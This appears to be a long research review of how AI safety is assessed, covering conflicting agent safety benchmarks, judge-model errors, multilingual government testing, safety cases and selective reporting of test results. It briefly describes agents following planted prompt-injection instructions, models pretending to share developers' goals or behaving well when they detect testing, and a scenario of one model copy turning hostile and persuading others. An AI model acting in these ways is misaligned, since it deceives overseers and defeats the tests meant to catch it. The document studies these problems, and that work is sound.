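One model could not complete AgentHarm. For the other 11, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so random rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these four tests agreed less than random rankings typically would. Recalculating W from the paper's rounded scores gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, and both are still below 0.25.

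The reversals are easiest to see in individual models. Each figure below is the percentage of cases that the benchmark counted as unsafe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

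GPT-5.4 tied for safest on AgentHarm and for least safe on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded 42% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick and no more than 2% of the time against any other model. Yet only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Llama 4 Maverick on ODCV-Bench.

Some of the changes in ranking are due to chance. Each model attempted only 50 AgentHarm tasks, so the margin of error runs from 1% to 13% for a score of 4%, and from 6% to 24% for a score of 12%. The order of the eight models that scored between 4% and 12% therefore means little. But chance cannot explain Grok's 74%, because the next-worst model scored 20%.

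A more important explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things. The property a test is meant to measure is called its construct. Refusing to help a fraudster, ignoring a planted instruction and resisting a tempting shortcut are different constructs, and a model can be good at one and bad at another, just as a patient can have good eyesight and high blood pressure. Li and colleagues call the result consistent with independent dimensions of safety. If the dimensions are independent, the low W is a reason to report four scores instead of one, but it doesn't show that any of the tests is faulty.

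Comparing two tests of the same construct helps to find a faulty one. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only such pair here, and they also match on four of the six axes. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it barely ranks them. The two sets of scores are still hard to reconcile, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every planted instruction in AgentDojo and none of the 50 in InjecAgent.

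Li and colleagues say the AgentDojo scores arise because highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They add that the models' order was similar across most of AgentDojo's settings, which suggests that the vulnerability is real. But the order would be just as similar if the scores were reversed, which they may be. The team calculated the attack rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" result. If that result records successful attacks, the models that look worst are actually the best.

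This is only a suspicion, but if correct, it would change the main finding. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to between 0.45 and 0.56, depending on how ties are treated, and makes Grok the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Reading a few transcripts would show whether the suspicion is correct.

### Tests with similar aims

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) offers a better comparison of tests that share an aim. It reports results for 26 small open models on five benchmark suites. Four of these, AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, mostly test how a model responds to unsafe requests. The fifth, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to detect social bias.

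The models' order changed from suite to suite, even among the four suites with similar aims. For example, Google's Gemma 2 did well on AirBench and HarmBench, while Meta's Llama 3.2 led on Simple Safety Tests. Shaik and colleagues do not report W, but warn that a model near the top of one ranking may be much lower in another.

They trace much of the instability to unclear answers. In most of these suites, a language model scores each answer 0 if harmful, 1 if safe and 0.5 if neither. Small models often write something too garbled or irrelevant to classify. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, 55% of the answers from a group of 16 models scored 0.5.

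Suppose one model answers every harmful request with nonsense, while another refuses half of them and complies with the rest. If unclear answers score 0.5, both models average 0.5. Counting unclear answers as safe raises the first model's score to a perfect 1, and counting them as harmful lowers it to 0, while the second model's score stays at 0.5. When Shaik and colleagues tried several rules for scoring unclear answers on the 16 models, the gap between a model's best and worst HarmBench rank averaged 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, which has shorter prompts and where only 6% of answers were unclear, the gap averaged less than one place.

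The labels also depended on which model judged the answers. GPT-4o and a large Llama model gave the same label to 75% of the HarmBench answers. Most of the differences were over whether an answer was clear enough to classify, and only 4% of answers were labeled safe by one judge and harmful by the other. On Simple Safety Tests, the judges' labels matched for 81% of answers, but 11% were labeled safe by one and harmful by the other. A suite can therefore produce a stable ranking even when its judges differ on which answers are harmful.

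Unclear answers are much rarer among larger models, at least on AirBench, so this problem may matter less for the models that most companies buy. The SALAD-Bench results also depend on how Shaik and colleagues converted its scores into three labels, using different cut-offs for different models. Still, the comparison shows that tests with similar aims can disagree because of a scoring rule that few leaderboard readers would think to check.

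### The same questions under different conditions

Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. Most benchmarks test a bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. But many products wrap the model in a scaffold, software that splits up tasks, calls tools or has the model check its own work.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusal of safe and unsafe requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

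Two of the scaffolds made little difference, each lowering the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points. One had the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate copy of the model, and combines the replies. In the process it usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering open-ended questions.

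Gringras then tested the effect of the format by asking 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on truthfulness and 4.8 on bias. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score with the options, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score without them. The higher scores do not necessarily mean that the models behaved more safely, because the grading method also changed. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a language model graded the open-ended ones.

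The averages also hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. These differences are more informative for ranking models than the study's headline comparison, in which the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. A hard benchmark can lower every model's score without changing their order, which changes only when a benchmark or a scaffold affects some models more than others.

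The way a tester reaches the model can also affect the results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's programming interface (API), which developers use to send questions from their own software. They asked the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, 401 questions from two benchmarks through both routes, with and without web search, three times each. Depending on the benchmark and the conditions, the model answered between 6% and 21% of the questions inconsistently.

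On SafetyBench, one of the two benchmarks, the API was more accurate without search (88.5% against 85.9%) and the website was more accurate with it (84.4% against 80.6%). To separate the effect of the interface from chance, Encarnación and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question. On BBQ without search, two API answers differed 8.9% of the time, two website answers differed 10% of the time, and an answer from each differed 13% of the time. So the interface had an effect, but most of the disagreement would have appeared even if the team had put each question to the same interface twice. The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether changing the interface would also change how several models rank.

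### What governments learned by testing together

An international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run into many of the same problems. It has agreed on some evaluation practices and published three joint testing exercises, whose main purpose was to improve testing methods.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A language model judged every answer, and people who knew the relevant language checked its judgments.

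The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the rate was no higher than 5%. Most often, the judge had passed an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, one user had a lock of hair from a named man and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model mentioned possible legal issues but explained what the test would require. The judge passed this answer, but the human annotator did not.

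Translation could also change what a prompt tested. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* would not involve infringement in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, trying several judges and sets of judging instructions, and running each test more than once.

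The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and most came from existing benchmarks, including AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Human annotators passed the larger agent on about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%. The larger agent did better in every language, so a noisy test can still detect a big difference, though a comparison of only two models is limited evidence about rankings.

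Judging agents was harder than judging chat answers. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes a judge failed to recognise a malicious request, such as an instruction to transfer money from stolen accounts. In other cases the agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the annotators counted as a failure and some judges as a pass. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

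The human labels were also imperfect. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run, and some tasks were ambiguous, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Agents also failed one group of harmless tasks if they could not use the tools. As with the garbled answers from small models, this counts inability as if it were danger. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous cases before testing, defining both passes and failures, and reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of risk. They also want more realistic tools, partly because some agents noticed that they were in a simulation.

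In a separate part of the exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open models on puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced the success rate of only one model.

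Repeat runs mattered more. Each model attempted every puzzle ten times, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other). A lab that ran each puzzle once would have missed this variation. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so future testers could use five runs as a rough guide.

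These exercises don't show how well the results would hold up if each institute ran the whole test itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's documented role and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote tasks and annotated answers, but there is no record of it running a model. Several other institutes ran parts of the tests or variations on them. Annotating someone else's results can reveal scoring errors, but showing that a method is repeatable requires separate teams to run the same test from start to finish.

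### Which disagreements a common protocol could remove

Two safety tests can disagree for four reasons, and a common protocol would affect each one differently.

| Source of disagreement | Example | How to recognise it | What a common protocol could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different constructs | A model refuses to help a fraudster but breaks rules to reach a target | Each test gives stable results, but the tests measure different properties | It cannot remove this, but it can require a separate score for each property |
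| Different conditions | Removing the answer options changes which model looks least sycophantic | The ranking changes when testers change one setting and keep the questions the same | Remove most of it by fixing the settings |
| Scoring error | A judge passes an answer that gives a warning and then the harmful information | Careful human annotators reject the judge's label | Reduce it if labs validate the scoring first, or hide it if they all share a faulty judge |
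| Chance | An agent solves a puzzle on one attempt and fails on the next | The result changes when testers repeat the identical test | Reduce it with more cases and repeat runs |

Using the same test conditions everywhere is the most straightforward improvement. If every lab tests the bare model with multiple-choice questions, the results will be easier to compare but may not apply to a product that uses map-reduce. Gringras concludes that testers need to check each configuration separately. A protocol could require one standard test for comparing models and another on the product as the buyer will use it.

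Scoring errors need more care, because labs that use the same faulty judge will agree with each other, just as the flawed complexity measures for explanations did. Reading the raw answers is a good safeguard. Gringras read them and found that a bug in the scoring software had created a false 48-point gap on a set of factual questions.

Chance is easier to deal with, but researchers often neglect it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper's own survey of 373 studies found no single protocol that covers several dimensions of safety and that labs apply consistently to the leading models.

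Li and colleagues propose a shared set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks, with margins of error. That would let buyers compare models on each risk, but they would still have to decide which risks matter most. A hospital whose agent reads emails from strangers should probably give most weight to prompt injection. If the agent only schedules staff and has a target for cutting costs, the hospital should worry more about the agent breaking rules to meet that target.

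## Do engineers agree on how to argue that an AI system is safe?

To decide whether to use a model, a hospital needs more than a good test score. It also needs an argument that the score means patients will be safe enough, and a safety case is that argument in writing. Engineers largely agree on what a safety case is, but they disagree about how much of a system's life it should cover, and some doubt that writing one makes anybody safer.

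### How a safety case fits together

A safety case consists of claims (statements that are true or false), evidence (such as test results), and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add a scope, which specifies the system, the setting and the assumptions under which the argument holds. They also place the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

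Part of a safety case for the triage model might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim 1: With the model, the department misses no more emergencies than nurses working alone, who miss 10%.
  - Scope: adult patients, the current version of the model, and a nurse who sees every patient and can overrule the model.
  - Argument: The department misses an emergency when the model rates it too low and the nurse accepts the rating. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 limit how often this happens.
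  - Claim 1.1: The model rates no more than 5% of emergencies too low. Evidence: a test on past cases that physicians rated without seeing the model's answers.
  - Claim 1.2: Nurses correct at least half of those low ratings. Evidence: a simulation in which nurses received some wrong ratings.

If claims 1.1 and 1.2 are true, the department seems to miss at most 2.5% of emergencies. But these claims don't cover cases where a nurse lowers a correct rating. If nurses did this to 8% of the emergencies that the model rated correctly, the department would miss another 7.6%, for a total of 10.1%. Claim 1 would then be false even though both pieces of evidence were sound.

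Developers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims appear as "goals" that branch into smaller goals until each one rests on evidence. A rival notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Buhl and colleagues point out that "argument" in this second notation means the link between a particular claim and its evidence, whereas they follow GSN in using the word for the whole hierarchy of claims. People also apply the notations differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a template for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

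### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for writing a safety case while developers build the machine-learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with software that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Each of AMLAS's six stages has an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the project's details.

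1. *Scoping.* Safety engineers work out what the car needs from the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. *Requirements.* Developers translate these needs into something they can measure during training. Here they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of location. The detector must reach it in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.
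3. *Data.* The images must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Some come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not appear on UK roads. The team also needs images of every realistic combination of conditions, of which the listed levels of rain, fog and so on allow up to 1,728. Images of heavy rain are scarce, so the team adds synthetic ones.
4. *Training.* Developers train many candidate models, test them on data they have held back, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They log the reason for each decision.
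5. *Verification.* Testers who work independently of the developers try the model on new data with extra hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. For some properties they can also use mathematical proof, for example to show how much simulated fog the model tolerates before it misclassifies a given image.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own hardware, which may need a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. They then monitor whether their assumptions still hold on the road.

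A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The translation in stage 2 is especially easy to get wrong, because a detector that rarely raises false alarms might reach 0.90 while still missing too many signs. Developers therefore have to show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among the method's open questions.

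Some of the harder tests of AMLAS have taken place in hospitals. One team applied it to a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, and found that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together just to define an unsafe treatment. Another applied it to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, staff discovered a hazard that nobody had listed during design, in which the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

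These projects show that people can use AMLAS on real products, but not that it reduces harm. The second project also shows why stage 6 includes monitoring. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. It would suit a triage model trained on past patients and their correct urgency ratings, but not Verily's app, which runs on a large language model.

### Test the finished model, or follow the hazards from the start?

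Researchers who work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took up safety cases in earnest in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds, in the order in which they expect developers to need them as models improve:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: the model could not cause one under the restrictions in place.
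- Trustworthiness: the model could cause one, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

To make an inability argument, experts list ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. They then design harmless tasks that anyone attempting these would have to be able to do, such as answering basic questions about the biology of weapons. Because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out, developers train it on demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails. They also need a margin of safety, since users will probably find better ways to use the model after its release.

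This kind of argument became harder to make in 2025. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models could help people make biological weapons.

Buhl and colleagues take a similar approach. In their sketch of a safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody can measure such a small probability by testing a model's abilities, so they argue instead that the model stays below certain capability thresholds. They accept that early safety cases will need substitutes like this.

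Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who work at York, reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that tests on a finished model are only one part of a safety case. They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions they made throughout its development, not because it got through tests without crashing.

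Their own method starts from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Developers first try to eliminate each hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, developers cannot remove every trace of dangerous chemistry and biology from the training data, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes get round the refusals, so developers add another safeguard and record the remaining risk. The paper's sample argument covers this hazard and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. For both, it requires evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

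The two schools agree more than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and withdraw approval if the case no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a "living document" and want developers to start it during design. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find the discussion too brief, and they object that Clymer's team built its framework around the decision to deploy.

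Clymer and colleagues recommend turning parts of safety cases into "hard standards" where appropriate. Their example from aviation is a requirement that a navigation system locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. Such a rule is easier to check than a long argument. Feakins and colleagues object to this too, arguing that rules are static, whereas safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets developers choose how to meet them.

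Yet the York researchers would like industry standards for particular AI hazards, modelled on the safety integrity levels that engineers use for cars. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about which parts of an argument should become rules, and when. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept safety cases for the newest models, learn from them which practices work, and turn those practices into rules for later models of similar capability.

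### What has no precedent in older industries

Frontier researchers have a good reason to rely on tests. Aircraft engineers can argue from design decisions because they can calculate the effects in advance, such as how a thicker blade will behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* emphasises that developers of large models mostly discover what a model can do after training it, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers are still unsure how the training data produce particular abilities. A record of careful design decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for these models than for aircraft.

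The product can also change after the hospital approves it. Many AI applications run on another company's model, and that company may update the model without notice. The hospital could then have a sound safety case for a model it no longer uses.

The most unusual problem is that an advanced model, unlike an engine, may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues expect this to make behavioural evidence less reliable, and think developers may need evidence from the model's internals or training instead. This partly supports the York school, because it makes the model's history important again. But safety engineering has no ready-made way to detect a deceptive model, and the York paper takes its evidence on deceptive alignment from frontier AI research. Developers can borrow the structure of the argument from older industries, but much of the evidence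 has to come from methods that are still immature.

### Does writing a safety case make anyone safer?

Some critics reject the premise that both schools share. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. Drawing on her work, Clymer and colleagues warn that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. In the triage example, a reviewer could check both pieces of evidence thoroughly and never think about the nurses who lower correct ratings.

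The best-known bad safety case was written for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review, recalled that outside contractors had produced large amounts of paperwork in 2004–05 declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The safety case missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety", with long and obscure documents, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and an assumption from the start that it was safe. Length remains a problem in other industries. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, safety cases for offshore installations now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

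Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety comes from organisations writing safety cases badly, and that a case based on real risk management is more than a formality. This is true, but not very reassuring if commercial pressure and tight deadlines regularly lead organisations to write bad ones.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to change what people looked for. Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea by having outside experts write a separate case against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither objection shows that adding a case against the system would fail. The second case directly addresses Leveson's worry, because it gives somebody the job of finding what the developer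 left out.

Ryan Greenblatt goes further in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, proposing that AI companies instead publish risk reports, which compile the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. Greenblatt worries that researchers who have to write a safety case may start to think like advocates and stop looking for signs of danger. Greenblatt also expects that developers would mostly write bad safety cases, and that pointing this out would not be enough to make anyone act. However, Greenblatt is open to a compromise in which the risk report includes a safety case and criticises it.

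The York reply is that a proper safety case already gathers evidence of risk throughout development. This addresses the complaint about missing evidence better than the complaint about motive, because the developer would still be defending its own system.

Researchers' experience with safety cases is mixed. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a post that collects their views, quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects their main benefit to be clearer thinking. Working on safety cases led Clymer to consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and then persuading the others. Even so, Clymer now prefers risk reports in the near term, because they take less work and encourage companies to disclose risks instead of explaining them away. An anonymous expert in the same post disagrees, arguing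 that developers want to release their models and so should have to justify doing so. Much of the dispute is about this burden of proof. A risk report may contain better information, but it doesn't require the company to show that its model is safe enough.

Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, and Michael Holloway reviewed techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. In their 2017 paper, they reported that proponents of these techniques usually supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. They then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers.

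The evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. Buhl and colleagues concede this, citing a 2021 paper by Habli, one of the York researchers, and others, but add that such evidence is hard to produce and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Serious accidents are too rare for an easy comparison of systems with and without safety cases. But practitioners' approval is weak support, since an engineer can write confident safety cases for years without learning which ones were wrong. A more practical experiment would be to plant flaws in safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. This would show whether reviewers can tell a good safety case from a bad one, though not whether safety cases prevent accidents.

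### How far developers use safety cases

By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than double the number at the start of the year. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers refer to safety cases in these frameworks. Some use safety cases, or an equivalent analysis, to justify their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. But adoption was limited and inconsistent, and experts still disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Even leading companies often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents, which makes it hard to keep a safety case up to date, as both schools recommend.

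According to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have committed to making safety cases once their models reach certain levels of risk, and have been practising how to make them. Few companies are trying to publish them. Clymer thinks developers could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth.

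Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports as well. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the third version of the company's safety policy, examines the first report, which is 104 pages long. The report informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically block a release. The commentary notes that the report omits some risks altogether and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, in which the company would explain each omission. A risk report describes a model's risks instead of defending the model, but it still has the problem that Leveson identified, because readers depend on the developer to decide which dangers to include.

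## What does the lack of agreement cost?

A developer that decides which dangers to report usually also decides how to test for them. Supporters of common standards argue that this freedom lets developers pick a test their system happens to pass, that buyers cannot compare systems tested in different ways, and that organisations will not pay for assurance whose quality they cannot judge. The first argument is largely arithmetic, because a system has more chances to pass when there are more tests to choose from, while the other two rest on surveys and interviews, many of them small.

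### Choosing the test that passes

Suppose ten methods exist for testing a triage model, and each wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If a regulator names the method, an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can try all ten and report whichever result it likes, the model gets ten chances. As long as the methods make their mistakes independently, the chance that it fails all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that it passes at least one is:

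1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A pass is much weaker evidence of safety when developers can choose the test method, even if the methods themselves are no less accurate. Suppose each method passes 95% of safe models, and 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe. With a fixed method, 855 safe models and 5 unsafe ones pass, so about one pass in 170 is wrong. With a free choice of method, nearly all 900 safe models pass, along with 40 unsafe ones, so about one pass in 24 is wrong.

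The 40% is an illustration, because nobody knows how independent real methods are. If the ten methods formed two families of five, and methods within a family always agreed, the figure would be about 10%. The disagreements between tests and between explanation methods give developers something to choose from, but they don't show that the errors are independent. Many tests also measure different things, so a pass may be correct, and the mistake may be advertising it as proof of general safety.

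This can happen without anyone cheating. Verily's researchers reported that their triage app had failed, although it would have passed if they had counted only the cases where all the physicians agreed. A company with a launch date to meet could plausibly have argued that only those cases have a right answer, and reported a pass.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the same problem in tests for bias. A developer can switch between measures of fairness until one looks good, or keep one measure and switch between groups of people. The paper treats the second trick as a form of p-hacking, in which a researcher makes many statistical comparisons and reports the favourable ones. Agreeing on a measure would not prevent this second trick. A standard would also have to specify which groups to compare.

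### Cherry-picked explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as a lender's rejection of an applicant. These explanations are easy to check, but several true ones usually exist for the same case, so the lender can choose which one to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the lender's real criterion.

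In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The model would have approved a man who earned €28,000 and was otherwise identical. It would also have approved a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. If the lender uses the standard criterion of changing the fewest features, it should give the first explanation, which changes two features rather than three and reveals that gender matters. But the lender can look at both explanations and then announce that it prefers the smallest overall distance, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That criterion is also standard, and it narrowly favours the second explanation, by 1.025 to 1.044, which doesn't reveal that gender matters.

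Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch this, using the Adult dataset of census records and a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. Their imaginary provider secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the code could see that it had not. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, an auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but checking 100 revealed eight that broke the claim.

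A larger experiment varied the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The team compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 cases. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations scored better on a common measure of quality even though they hid any role the sensitive features played. These experiments show that cherry-picking is easy and hard to detect, but it is unknown how often real lenders do it.

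### Safety scores that rise on their own

A developer can also choose tests that its next model will do well on without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it. Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training. Truthfulness scores rose with capability, while scores for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had a fairly weak link to it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and on the risk of helping to make weapons.

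A company that trains a bigger model and reports only its truthfulness can therefore present an improvement that came from the model's size as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing, though it also says that the benchmarks often measure capability inadvertently. The truthfulness score may well be accurate. A more capable triage model may also miss fewer emergencies, which benefits patients whatever the cause. But the company misleads people when it credits the improvement to safety work and leaves out the tests that got worse.

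Convergence may not help here. A shared set of tests would expose the decline if the tests included sycophancy, but would hide it for every developer if they came from the half of the benchmarks that do not show it. The study is also two years old, and the correlations may differ for current models.

### Would disclosure be enough?

Selection requires choosing a method after seeing the results, so banning that might work as well as requiring a common method. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for this reason. An AI developer could record its test, cases, scoring rule and pass mark before running the test. An unsafe model's chance of passing would then fall back to 5%, even if ten developers each registered a different method.

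This reply is good in theory, but a software developer can try ten tests in an afternoon and register the one it passed, whereas a drug company can hardly run a secret trial on hundreds of patients and register it afterwards. Hinns and colleagues found the same weakness in disclosure generally. An auditor with all the code can confirm that the stated procedure gives the stated results, but cannot see the runs that the provider left out. They recommend rules that fix the random seeds in advance or require results from many seeds. They also want sectors such as banking to agree on which methods and ranking criteria to use, so they end up favouring convergence, at least within a sector.

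Someone other than the developer could also choose the method. If a hospital picked the test after the developer had frozen the model, the developer could not choose whichever test gave the best result, and another hospital could still pick a different test. But the hospital would need staff who know how to choose a test.

Existing schemes for disclosure do not go this far. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may be selective in what they disclose in model cards, the documents that describe their models. It argues that selective disclosure is harder to keep up if the card has to match the model's licence and usage policy, and it recommends outside audits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a layer on top of published test results that flags scores that are not comparable. It covers only what developers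 have published, so it cannot reveal tests that a developer ran but did not report. The paper describes plans for links to preregistration and audit records "once such systems are implemented", but for now preregistration of AI safety tests is mostly a proposal.

### Can buyers compare systems?

Even with perfect preregistration, a hospital could have ten honest results and be unable to compare them. The UK government had heard this complaint by 2022, when CDEI published *Industry temperature check*. The report draws on two ministerial roundtables, a symposium, an unstated number of interviews, and an online survey with 41 respondents from recruitment, finance and automated vehicles. Participants said that each assurance provider might use its own metrics and measurement techniques, which made it hard to tell which provider or technique suited their system.

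The survey suggests that other problems bothered respondents more than choosing a technique or standard. They picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector, and difficulty in making that choice was a low priority in recruitment and automated vehicles and a medium one in finance. Lack of knowledge and skills was a high priority in all three. Respondents from the vehicle sector also gave high priority to a shortage of relevant standards, but CDEI points to a database of more than 175 published ones, so at least part of that barrier was that people didn't know what existed.

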